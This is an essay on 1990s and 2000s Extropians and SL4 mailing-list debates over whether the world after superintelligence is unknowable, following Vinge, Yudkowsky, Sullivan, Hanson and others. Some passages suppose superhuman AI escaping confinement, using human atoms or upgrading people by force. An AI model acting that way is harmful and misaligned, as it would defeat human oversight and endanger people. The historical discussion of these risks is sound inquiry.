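# Is the singularity unknowable? The debates on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists

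## What did Vinge claim, and where was it argued over?

The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "technological singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the change in the world that follows. He argued that people living before this event could not foresee the world after it. From 1996 into the 2000s, members of two email discussion lists, Extropians and SL4, debated whether he was right and, if so, whether it made sense to plan for such a future. They discussed *superintelligence*, a mind far more capable than any human. They also called such a mind a "Power", a word from Vinge's fiction, or a "post-singularity entity".

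### The argument of 1993

Vinge published a short piece on the singularity in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The full argument is in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he wrote for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers that "wake up", from large networks that wake up together with their users, from interfaces so close that a person and a computer count as one superhuman thinker, or from biological improvement of the brain. All but the last depend largely on better hardware, and because hardware had improved steadily for decades, he expected success within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also allowed that it might never come, because single neurons might compute far more than most researchers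 supposed. In that case, the computers of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and progress might level off into a rich but stagnant age.

Vinge then argued that progress would speed up. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tests solutions by whether creatures survive. Humans can test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. In Vinge's view, minds that ran such simulations even faster would differ from us as much as we differ from the lower animals. Such minds could also design better minds, so each generation might produce the next one faster. The statistician I. J. Good had described this loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Good added the condition that the first such machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge thought this missed the disturbing part,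 which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge therefore concluded that the singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". People learned what they know about economies, wars and inventions in a world where humans were the cleverest agents, and this would no longer be true after the singularity.

The argument about speed gives reasons to expect a large, fast change, but such a change could still be easy to foresee. To argue that the future was opaque, Vinge relied on two other things. He reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate technology with care, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". This is evidence that superhuman characters are hard to write, but it falls well short of showing that every belief about them is worthless. He also compared the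 singularity to the rise of humankind among the animals, but openly acknowledged the limits of that comparison, writing that he had only analogies to point to for what would happen a month or two afterward.

The comparison with animals fits some superhuman minds better than others. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours running very fast, and "strong superhumanity" for one that differs from ours in more than speed. He doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed, even for a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight. But a weakly superhuman mind would still think human thoughts, and an observer could presumably follow them in a slowed-down transcript. The case for unknowability therefore depends on strong superhumanity, about which Vinge could say little except that the difference "appears to be profound".

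Vinge himself made predictions about what would follow the singularity. In the same essay, he forecasts that superhuman minds will communicate at bandwidths far above speech, that pieces of a self will be copied and merged, and that attempts to confine such minds will fail. He describes human extinction as one possible outcome. He also says that humans, who set the initial conditions, have some freedom to make things go less badly, though it may not be clear how. A reader who accepts without qualification his statement that our models must be discarded has to discard these forecasts too.

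### What Vinge took from mathematics and physics

The word "singularity" predates Vinge's use of it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress and of "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge saw superhuman minds as the essence of the singularity, and thought that without them there would only be a glut of technical riches.

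In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving as it does nearby. The function 1/*x* is smooth everywhere except at *x* = 0, where it has no value, and it grows without limit near that point. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the equations give infinite curvature at the centre of a simple black hole, which physicists commonly take as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. Vinge used the term for this kind of failure. In a 1998 reply to commentators, he explained the metaphor as "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary.

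Vinge did not mean that anything becomes infinite, and he conceded that the name's greatest weakness was probably that it suggested this. In his 1993 essay he wrote of an "exponential runaway", and an exponential curve such as 2^*t*, however steep, is finite at every date *t*. A curve such as 1/(*T* − *t*) grows past every limit as the date approaches *T*, but Vinge's argument does not require progress to follow such a curve.

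In 1995 Vinge gave Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine a much stronger explanation of the name. He said the reason for speaking of a singularity is that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". The Elon/Pew Predictions Database, a collection of early forecasts about the internet, includes the passage.

This does not match the explanation of 1998, because a more complicated model may succeed where a simple one fails, but no model can succeed if things are completely unknowable. Even the 1993 essay exists in two versions that differ slightly in meaning. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a lightly revised text, "our old models" must be discarded, which leaves room for new ones. That difference may be only an editor's change, and a remark in a magazine interview is not a considered thesis either. Still, people attacking or defending "Vinge's claim" in the late 1990s could have meant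 any of several claims.

### Three readings of "unknowable"

On the mildest reading, events after the singularity are hard to forecast. This can be true even of things we understand well, such as the weather. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere but cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months away.

A different reading is that perhaps a human could never follow what a superintelligence thinks, or why. The results could still be predictable, just as a patient who cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning can still expect the operation to remove their appendix.

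The most sweeping reading, the *strong unknowability claim*, is that humans can know nothing useful about the world after superintelligence. It does not follow from either of the other two, since poor forecasts can be better than none, and people often predict what they do not understand. It is the only one of the three that would make planning pointless. The *weak unknowability claim* is that progress after superintelligence would be much harder to understand than past progress, which is close to how Vinge restated his position in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson, one of his critics, found little to object to in that version. In *Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson wrote that Vinge did not seem to mean "unknowable" literally but "for some reason" still liked the word.

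The noun caused as much trouble as the adjective. In 1998 the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported a distinction that Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, had drawn between three things people meant by "singularity":

- **Transcension.** Humans change, by augmentation or by moving their minds into computers, into something completely different and unknowable.
- **Inflexion point.** Progress follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the place where the curve stops steepening and starts to level off.
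- **Prediction horizon**, or wall. There is a date after which people today can no longer predict or understand much of what happens, because it gets too strange.

Only transcension implies that the beings on the far side are unknowable in themselves. Progress is fastest at an inflexion point, but someone who knew the shape of the curve could forecast the rest of it. A prediction horizon depends on the forecaster as much as on the future. It may recede as time passes, so that people in 2020 could forecast beyond a date that people in 1995 could not. Broderick made the related point that the wall resembles transcension only because of our ignorance.

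Sandberg thought transcension was the most dangerous of these ideas because it overwhelms people. He complained that many discussions ended with someone saying that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might end one by invoking the will of God. Vinge replied that the prediction horizon was part of what he had wanted the word "singularity" to convey.

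### The Extropians list

The Extropians took their name from "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians who wanted to use technology to go beyond the limits of nature and biology. The "prime mover" was Max More, a thirty-year-old from Bristol living in the United States. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report*, More first published the journal *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell in 1990, and the institute launched its email list in 1991. More himself put the beginning "in 1991 or 1992" in *Re: Nextropians*, a 1999 message to the list.

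Some members, including Yudkowsky, then a young self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, thought the list had begun in 1996. Another member, Harvey Newstrom, corrected him. *Re: Nextropians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) quotes Newstrom as explaining that the list had once been for paying members only, that they could not copy its messages to anyone else, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky replied, largely in capitals, comparing the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More then told him to relax, saying that he himself had practically all of the messages. But private copies are of little help to a historian, so it is hard to check what members made of Vinge's essay in the first years after it appeared.

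The Extropians list had unusually prominent members for a hobbyists' forum. *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names several, including Yudkowsky, Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and the cryptography enthusiasts Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo. In September 1998, Hanson held the open part of a debate on Vinge's idea on the list, which he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

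### From Extropians to SL4

In April 1999 Yudkowsky announced a mailing list with a narrower purpose, for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he called the Extropians list "the original parent" of the new one and praised its members for "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". He also recorded three standing complaints about the older list: too little talk of practical matters, nobody with the resources to act, and too many poor posts. He planned to approve every subscriber to the new list himself. He barred debate about the singularity itself, philosophy and ethics, and directed anyone who wanted such debate back to the Extropians list.

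SL4 followed within a year and reopened discussion of the large questions. Its name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of attitudes to future technology, where even the singularity no longer shocks. Yudkowsky (2000) explained in *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that a shock level measures what a person can accept calmly, not how much they have heard about. Someone at level 2, for example, is comfortable with the idea of exploring the galaxy. He placed New Agers at about minus 3 because pyramids still impressed them. A participant's memoir on LessWrong, *my recollection of how this all got started*, describes SL4 as splitting off from Extropians so that people could talk coherently about the most shocking ideas, above all artificial general intelligence.

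The SL4 list existed by March 2000. In *washington post article*, a message of 2 April 2000, Greg A (2000) answers one sent to the SL4 address on 12 March, about the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning that new technologies might bring "something like extinction". Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000, which is consistent with this. LessWrong's *history of less wrong* says Yudkowsky created the list "around 2001", which is too late.

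SL4 had firmer rules than its parent list, Extropians. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics. Relations stayed friendly. The Extropy Institute lent its server for that chat, and members moved between the lists. For example, Arctic Fox (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, pointed a fellow Extropian to SL4 for its discussions of an open-source seed AI, meaning an AI that starts below or near human level and improves itself by rewriting its own design.

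Wei Dai's website has archives of both lists, but there is a gap in the Extropians record. A reader commenting on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a recent tool for exploring the old posts, noted that the archive of the successor list, extropy-chat, starts about a year and a half after Wei Dai's copy ends.

The main dates, from Vinge's essay to the blog where several of the debaters met again, are these:

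- **March 1993:** Vinge presents his essay at the NASA symposium.
- **1995:** *Wired* prints the "completely unknowable" remark.
- **18 November 1996:** Yudkowsky writes the first version of "Staring into the Singularity".
- **September 1998:** Vinge and his critics debate on the Extropians list.
- **April 1999:** Yudkowsky launches the Singularitarian list.
- **6 February 2000:** The first message goes out on SL4.
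- **July 2000:** Yudkowsky and colleagues incorporate the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, today the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- **November 2006:** Hanson starts the blog Overcoming Bias, with Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Finney and Sandberg among its early contributors.

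## Why did Yudkowsky first hold that the singularity is beyond human understanding?

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading, on page 47, of a time when "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied" and the world passes "beyond our understanding". He immediately thought Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. Vinge's sentence has the same tension as his other explanations of "singularity", and Yudkowsky adopted the claim that the world would pass beyond our understanding.

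A few months later he published "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites*, his announcement to the Extropians list on 18 November, Yudkowsky (1996) described the essay as an attempt to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and to explain "the futility of discussing Life After Singularity". This comes very close to the strong unknowability claim. By September 1998 he thought he had got "large chunks of it wrong", but he kept revising it, and *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is dated 27 May 2001. The passages on comprehension quoted below come from the 1996 text, as list members copied it into their messages. The passage on computing speed is the one Hanson copied in September 1998.

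### The doubling example

Yudkowsky introduced the singularity with some arithmetic. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that computers then reach human level and take over the research. Their first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

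2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After *n* doublings, the speed has grown by a factor of 2^*n* and 4 − 4/2^*n* years have passed. At each doubling, the speed is 4/(4 − *t*) times what it was at the start, where *t* is the number of years elapsed. This curve has the form 1/(*T* − *t*), which Vinge's own argument did not need. Yudkowsky wrote that computing power "goes to infinity" at the end of the four years, whereas doubling at the old rate would have made computers only four times faster. In the 1998 text he expected human-level computers in about 2035. The date is 2021 in the later opening, which Papworth (2005) copied into a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

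The sum comes to four years only if every part of the work speeds up along with the thinking. The twenty-first doubling would take one minute, and in that minute the machines would have to design, manufacture and install their own replacements. If each doubling also needs three months in a chip factory, however fast the designers think, the doubling time shrinks towards three months but never falls below it. Progress would then be extremely fast, but finite at every date.

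On 18 September 1998 Hanson called the passage the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but objected that he could not tell whose thinking was supposed to set the pace. If it was the thinking of all humanity, hardware should have improved as the population grew. But for a long time hardware did not improve at all, and doubling times had not tracked the tripling of the population since 1930. If only hardware researchers counted, doubling times should have fallen as their numbers rose. Hanson believed this had not happened either, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that hiring twice as many researchers next year would halve the doubling time, and he could not see how Yudkowsky meant to measure the *quality* of thought as it improved.

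Hanson's evidence is about the number of researchers, while Yudkowsky's example is about their speed. Twice as many people may duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, but one person who thinks twice as fast gets through every mental step in half the time. Damien Sullivan, another list member, raised an objection the same day that is harder to answer. Engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, he pointed out. This feedback had been running for years, and he saw no reason for it to become explosive rather than exponential. Yudkowsky could answer that human minds were still the slow part of that loop and that AI would remove them. But something else, such as the factory, might then become the slow part.

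Yudkowsky replied within hours that he had meant the example as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that the situation was implausible, since nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. But he still thought the example useful as a "least-case argument". He asked whether his critics would accept that the world in a million or a billion years would look to us as if it had gone through a singularity. If so, he thought, they disagreed with him only about the speed. However, a reader can agree that such a world would look very strange and still think that somebody could explain it to us.

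*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) replaced the sum with a more careful model. An AI that becomes more intelligent can make its own code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. Suppose, for simplicity, that each gain is *r* times as large as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − *r*) times the first and progress stalls. If *r* is 1 or more, they continue without limit. Yudkowsky called the point where the process becomes self-sustaining the "Transcend Point". He expected an AI to get stuck somewhere below human level and then shoot past it, but he described this as a guess. He said that Max More, who expected no quick jump from human-level to superhuman AI, could be right.

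By March 2000, Yudkowsky had complained in a letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* about a columnist who defined the singularity by the pace of change and by "asymptotic graphs of processing power". He wrote that this was not the historical meaning of the word, though his own earlier essay had described such a graph in words.

### What a smarter mind would find obvious

Yudkowsky's claim that humans could not understand the Powers rested on a different part of the essay, a theory of smartness. He quoted its first paragraph to the list on 3 December 1996. He defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. All four depend on the mind's "semantic primitives", the ideas it handles as single units, and on how it can combine them.

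Yudkowsky compared the gap between inventing and comprehending to the gap between P and NP in computer science. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if the puzzle was hard to solve. The comparison fits poorly with his conclusion, because it suggests that humans might understand many ideas they could never have come up with.

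He then imagined a step he called a "Perceptual Transcend", after which everything a mind could previously comprehend is obvious to it in retrospect, and everything it could previously invent is obvious straight away. The mind now uses whole theories as single units, where before it had to assemble them. A mind one such step above us would see all human knowledge "in a single flash of experience", as we see a picture. Yudkowsky thought enough computing power would make this fairly easy to build, and that one step would be a singularity "for all intents and purposes". He left open whether a Power could also invent a new *kind* of thought. He added that the idea had taken him "maybe thirty seconds" to invent and that the Powers could probably do better.

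Something like this already happens between people. A strong chess player understands at a glance a position that a beginner must work out piece by piece, but the beginner can follow if the expert explains it slowly. A Power's explanation might be absurdly long. If each of its basic ideas took a book to explain and one thought combined a thousand of them, a human would have to read a thousand books to follow that thought. That would make human understanding slow, perhaps hopelessly so, but Yudkowsky had claimed that it was impossible.

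### Sullivan's answer

Sullivan (1996), who posted as "Twirlip of Greymist", had already objected to this in *PHIL*, a message of 29 November also titled "Counter-Yudkowsky". He began by quoting the essay, "The Powers are beyond our ability to comprehend. Get the picture?", and answered, "No. I don't." He said he had seen nothing to show that belief in such Powers was more than religious faith.

Sullivan argued from the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an idealised machine that follows a table of simple rules to read and write symbols on a tape. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other such machine, given a description of that machine and enough tape and time. Sullivan thought that many humans, at least, can act as universal machines by following rules with pencil and paper. If so, a human could eventually compute anything a Power could. Powers might think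 faster and hold more in mind, but Sullivan compared this to the difference between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes. He saw no evidence of a difference in kind between humans and anything above them, like the one between a wristwatch and any computer. He concluded that no Power could do anything that "a liberal-minded cosmopolitan could not understand, given time and data".

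Yudkowsky replied the next day that he had "a totally irrefutable answer" but that it was too early to give it, and he offered some refutable ones in the meantime. He asked whether someone who had lost their visual cortex, and with it the ability to picture a flat surface, could comprehend an Escher drawing. He thought they could, but "only intellectually", as a puzzle about which constraints fit together. In the same way, a human might need billions of lifetimes to trace the causes behind something a Power invented offhand.

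In his next message, Sullivan adopted Yudkowsky's distinction between inventing and comprehending. He expected Powers to be vastly better than humans at inventing but no better at comprehending. He illustrated this with three imaginary programming languages from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. BlooP allows only loops whose length is limited in advance. FlooP drops this restriction and can compute anything that any known kind of computer can. GlooP would be more powerful still, but there may be no such language. In Sullivan's analogy, a BlooP program that admired FlooP might wrongly infer that something stood as far above FlooP as FlooP stood above BlooP. Sullivan suspected that Yudkowsky was making the same mistake about minds, and that the power to comprehend might level off at "some universal point".

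Yudkowsky also saw that a world could be easy to understand and still be a catastrophe. His example was someone who turns the Earth into a giant brain to solve one game of FreeCell, the card game that came with Windows. He wrote that anyone could understand this, but that he would still call it a singularity.

On 3 December, Yudkowsky answered that humans could simulate a Power's basic ideas only "through billions of years of labor", which made the theory of Turing machines "practically irrelevant". Sullivan replied, "You've just conceded my points". He argued that a dog could not arrive at human thought even if it ran for a billion years, whereas a human with that much time could simulate a Power. He had only ever disputed a "super-strong Singularity", in which the Powers work on a level that humans cannot reach at all.

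By this point much of the quarrel was over the words "given time". Sullivan meant that a human could understand such a mind in principle, while Yudkowsky was asking whether one could do so in practice. Anyone who has to plan before the singularity needs to know what is possible in practice, since they don't have a billion years to work through a simulation with a pencil. But Sullivan had also assumed that a human who simulates a mind comes to understand it by doing so, and Yudkowsky had not yet challenged this.

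### The complexity barrier

Yudkowsky held in 1998 that the singularity is beyond human understanding. In *Singularity Analysis*, he called Sullivan's theory "flat wrong", but added that this was much better than being "not even wrong". One of the two obstacles he named to understanding the singularity was the *complexity barrier*, his term for processes too complex for a human brain to represent or understand.

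Yudkowsky asked readers to consider a process whose output no Turing machine with fewer than 10^18 states can produce. The "states" are, roughly, the lines in the machine's table of rules. A human with unlimited paper and time could carry out the process one step at a time and understand each step. But the brain has only about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its cells, so it could never hold the whole process. He compared the human simulating the process to the silicon atoms in a computer chip, which carry out a program without understanding it.

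The comparison between states and synapses still holds when the table of states is measured in bits. Writing out the table takes more than 10^18 bits, which is over ten thousand bits for every synapse in the brain. Nobody can shorten it by much, because Yudkowsky stipulated that no smaller machine will do.

Yudkowsky doubted that a real superintelligence would use anything so large, so he added an argument about small programs. A repetitive program is easy to read because a reader can predict each part from the others. A very good programmer removes the repetition, which makes the program shorter and harder to follow. A human might hold all of a superintelligence's code in mind and still not grasp important facts about what it does. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page, but a person can know them all without knowing who would win with perfect play. Yudkowsky suspected that humans could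 fail to understand a model with only a few dozen parts if the parts interacted in too many ways.

He ended with the example of a dog trained to push the tokens of a Turing machine around, which would understand nothing of the computation. The example bears on Sullivan's 1996 reply, which distinguished humans from dogs by their ability to simulate. If a trained dog can simulate too, that ability doesn't prove understanding. Sullivan could still point out that a human, unlike the dog, can stop the simulation, change something, see what happens and write down a summary. This might produce some understanding, but not necessarily enough.

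So Yudkowsky seems to have the stronger argument about simulation. But he assumed that understanding a process means representing all of it, and people often understand one by representing much less. A litre of air holds more than 10^22 molecules, too many for anyone to track, but anyone who knows the amount of air, its volume and its temperature can calculate its pressure. A process can be too complex to follow in detail and still have large-scale effects that are easy to predict. Counting states and synapses does not settle whether this is true of a superintelligence.

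### The simplicity barrier

Yudkowsky's other obstacle, the *simplicity barrier*, is the loss of the basic conditions on which human expectations rest. He thought people usually imagine the future by changing one thing about the present world. Programmers also modify more than they rebuild, because they are short of time and patience. A superintelligence would have plenty of both and could start from scratch. Yudkowsky therefore required anyone arguing about life after the singularity to be able to explain the argument to a blank-slate AI, without relying on anything that merely happens to be true of human life.

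Yudkowsky expected three foundations of everyday life to disappear. The first was evolution. A superintelligence would design things better than natural selection does, and its designs would carry no leftovers from the struggle to survive and reproduce. The second was physics on the everyday scale, which he considered "hideously wasteful". A basketball in flight, for example, uses an astronomical number of particles to trace a curve that a computer could work out with a simple calculation. A superintelligence would simulate the ball and use the matter for computing. The third was game theory, the mathematics of how agents choose when the result depends on what others choose. Yudkowsky traced most social emotions, and almost all of human society, back to it. Superintelligences might not compete at all, and if they did, their methods would look nothing like ours. Without these three foundations,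 he argued, "the entire causal network evaporates", and even a small change to one of them would be amplified by the time it reached everyday life.

Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that humans might survive unchanged, perhaps in a protected society of their own. He accepted that this could happen, but his claim was about what happens inside the singularity, and such people would be outside it.

The simplicity barrier is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which superintelligences trade, quarrel and fall in love. It is a much weaker objection to arguments from general principles, several of which Yudkowsky used himself. For example, he made the fairly specific forecast that a superintelligence would turn basketballs into computers, because it would want computing power and basketballs leave potential computing power unused. This forecast also relies on the physics of small particles, which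 he did not expect to change.

His treatment of game theory is weaker. Human jealousy and friendship might disappear, but the mathematics would still apply wherever two agents had to consider each other's actions. Earlier in the same essay, he had considered a pact in which superintelligences agree, for game-theoretic reasons, to leave a tiny share of their resources to the species that created them. He thought this unlikely, but not meaningless. He also did not show that small changes to a foundation must grow. For example, a program can run unchanged on a new processor, even though the hardware underneath it is different.

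### What an observer might still see

In his reply to Sullivan, Yudkowsky conceded that the behaviour of superintelligences that humans could observe might not be as dense as their thoughts. He wrote that it might instead "obey a few simple rules that anyone can understand", and that he "might even bet on" this.

To Yudkowsky, humanity's fate seemed to depend on three yes-or-no questions, and he said he did not have "the vaguest idea" what the answers were. The questions were these: whether superintelligences would still care about efficiency, and so have a use for our atoms; whether they would consider humans valuable; and, if so, whether they would upgrade humans by force. If they needed the atoms and saw no value in humans, everyone would die. If they valued humans and were willing to use force, people would become superintelligences too. If they valued humans but would not force them,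 people might live on in a simulated world until they were ready to change. Yudkowsky's uncertainty about the answers came from his early view of AI goals and morality.

The outcome could still be as unpredictable as a coin toss, but it would not be incomprehensible, since anyone can understand extinction. Even partial evidence about what a superintelligence would want could also help a forecaster judge which of these futures are more likely. Yudkowsky was already making judgements of this kind in the same essay, which lists sixteen ways in which humans and superintelligences might end up in the same world without the humans being swept away, with a rough plausibility for each. He gave a "moderate probability" to the idea that superintelligences would leave our universe, and thought it "not plausible" that they would stay and politely refuse to interfere.

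Near the end of *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky restated his thesis with a list of qualifications. He wrote that a superhuman intelligence would always be beyond human comprehension "in the internal processes if not necessarily the external goals". He thought the exceptions improbable, so he then repeated that the singularity is beyond our comprehension. But someone who wants to know whether humans will survive is asking mainly about the external goals.

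## What did the critics of 1998 say could still be known?

In July 1998, two months before Hanson's debate on Vinge's idea, members of the Extropians list were arguing about whether anyone could put probabilities on what a superintelligence would do. Dan Clemmensen thought this was impossible for any action the laws of physics allow. He was therefore much more interested in forecasts up to the arrival of a superintelligence than in later ones. Hanson replied that Clemmensen's claim, taken literally, seemed "clearly false", and asked what he meant by it.

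### The July thread

Another member, Eugene Leitl, sided with Clemmensen. Hanson asked him whether forecasts from 1998 about the year 2098 were no more accurate than those an ancestor might have made in 1898. Leitl answered "Essentially, yes", assuming that the singularity came before 2098. Clemmensen conceded that the 1998 forecasts would be slightly better, because people in 1998 understood physics better and could rule out more possibilities.

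Hanson answered that a forecaster only has to give a higher probability to what turns out to be right, and need not rule anything out. He listed quantities to forecast, such as how many descendants his ancestor would have in 2098, what they would weigh and how long they would live. A forecast can improve by becoming less certain. Suppose the ancestor was 99% sure that these descendants would have ordinary human bodies, while a forecaster in 1998 put the chance at 50%. The 1998 forecaster gave the right answer about half the ancestor's probability if they do have such bodies, and fifty times the ancestor's probability if they don't.

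Clemmensen called this true but "not very helpful". He thought a forecaster who knew a singularity was coming would still have to treat all physically possible futures as equally likely. But "equally likely" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to divide up the futures. Survival gets a probability of one half if the options are that humans survive or die out, but three quarters if the list has three kinds of survival and one kind of extinction.

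Clemmensen's argument about motives was better. Hanson had pointed out that most people can't calculate the temperature of a black hole either, though others can. Clemmensen replied that he could consult an expert on black holes, but that there were no experts on the motives of superintelligences. Hanson asked why intelligence should affect motives so strongly, since it seemed to him to change a creature's tactics much more than its basic purposes. Clemmensen asked whether human motives were less complex than those of ants. They are surely more complex, but people and ants differ in much more than intelligence, so the comparison doesn't show that intelligence is the reason.

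On 20 July, Hanson argued that knowledge of the future grows gradually. He said that people knew more about 2098 in 1998 than in 1898, and would probably know more again ten years later, so he saw no "cliff" beyond which people know nothing. He also thought that experts on banking or art already knew things that would help forecast banking or art after the singularity. Leitl objected that there might be no banking or art by then. He added that most old predictions now look ludicrous, and that people at the time could not tell which few would turn out well.

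Hanson replied that events are always harder to predict the further ahead they are. Leitl's claim required a special time *S* that makes forecasts across it harder than equally long forecasts that do not cross it, and Hanson asked for an argument that such a time exists. Leitl had said that a posthuman he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that there was a vast region between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible.

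The point about motives is probably the best argument for a special time. Forecasts about people rely on knowledge of human motives, which may not apply to a new kind of mind. This would make forecasting harder at *S*, perhaps much harder, but other knowledge would still apply after it. Sullivan added that people can sometimes imagine things they can't predict. He wrote that nobody in 1798 could have predicted what 1898 would be like, but Benjamin Franklin had already thought of cryonics, the preservation of bodies for later revival.

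### The organised discussion

Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Hanson reported that the list included I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian, but none of them was among the thirteen who commented. Vinge answered the comments, and an open debate followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

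Several contributions to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) dealt mainly with speed. Max More, for example, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms. A slower change could be easier to follow, but it would not make the minds easier to understand. Hanson, Nielsen and Bostrom addressed that problem directly in their comments, as did Hal Finney on the list.

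### Goldfish, children and abstract thought

Vinge had compared humans trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson objected that this places all minds on a single ladder, where no creature can understand anything about those much higher up. He thought the sciences of language, logic and computation pointed instead to a sharp divide between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, even of other goldfish.

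Hanson thought that a creature that can think abstractly is limited mainly by how much it knows about minds. He allowed that the best account of some future mind might need concepts nobody had yet, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop them or learn them from someone else. He noted how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in only a few years.

This is a good reply to the goldfish comparison, but there might be another divide above humans. Sullivan had argued from universal computation that no such divide exists, and Yudkowsky had answered that a process may be too complex for one brain to hold. Hanson argued that this kind of limit applies to individuals and not to humanity as a whole, since groups already understand things that none of their members does. In the September debate, Sullivan gave the example of the Boeing 747, which he had heard no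 single person fully understands. However, specialists can study the parts of an aircraft separately. An engineer can work on the landing gear while knowing only a few facts about the engines. If every part of a mind affected every other part, adding more specialists might not help much.

List member James Ganong compared people before the singularity to children trying to understand adults, and concluded that nobody could say anything meaningful about what came after it. Hanson drew the opposite conclusion, because children work at understanding adults full time and nearly all of them succeed. But children grow adult brains as they learn. The comparison therefore supports the idea that people could understand posthumans by becoming them, which is less useful to someone making a forecast beforehand.

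### What insects know about people

Finney started from a comparison in which posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects. In a message of 21 July, which he reposted on 7 September, he granted that insects don't understand people. But they probably don't understand anything, so the comparison isn't very informative until "understanding" is replaced by something insects can do.

Finney argued that humans might predict simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts, much as insects do with humans. A butterfly's instincts amount to a model of its world, which lets it find flowers, avoid predators and rest when it needs to. The model contains almost nothing about people, but it does make the butterfly avoid large animals, including people who try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have even thrived alongside humans. In Finney's view, insects' models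 of humans are reasonably effective at the level of detail that insects deal with.

Finney's argument shows that prediction does not require much understanding, but it gives less assurance that the predictions will cover what matters most. A butterfly that flees from large animals may escape a net, but the same instinct does not protect it from an insecticide or from a farmer who ploughs up the meadow. Natural selection also shaped the instincts of insects over many generations, as those that responded badly died, and humans would have no such history with superintelligences.

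Hanson liked the analysis but was more disturbed by another part of the comparison, that humans have little use for ants and usually kill them when they can. He blamed this on people's inability to bargain with them. If people could offer ants a cup of syrup for clearing the dust from a marked area, he wrote, they would love ants. Simple software is usually stupider than ants, but people keep it because they can tell it what to do. Hanson thought that human language was flexible enough for posthumans to explain any job that humans could do. If posthumans still had no use for humans, the likely reason was that something else could do the work better or more cheaply, rather than that humans couldn't understand the request.

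### Limits that apply to any mind

Vinge had said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity, which Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, took to mean "unpredictable". In Nielsen's view, an event is predictable if its possible outcomes are not all equally probable. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability that he would. By this standard, Nielsen found it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world with superintelligent AI.

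He also questioned whether such an AI would take over everything that people care about. The physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and humans and bacteria can each be called the dominant species on Earth. If AIs occupied a different niche from ours, parts of human life might remain as predictable as before.

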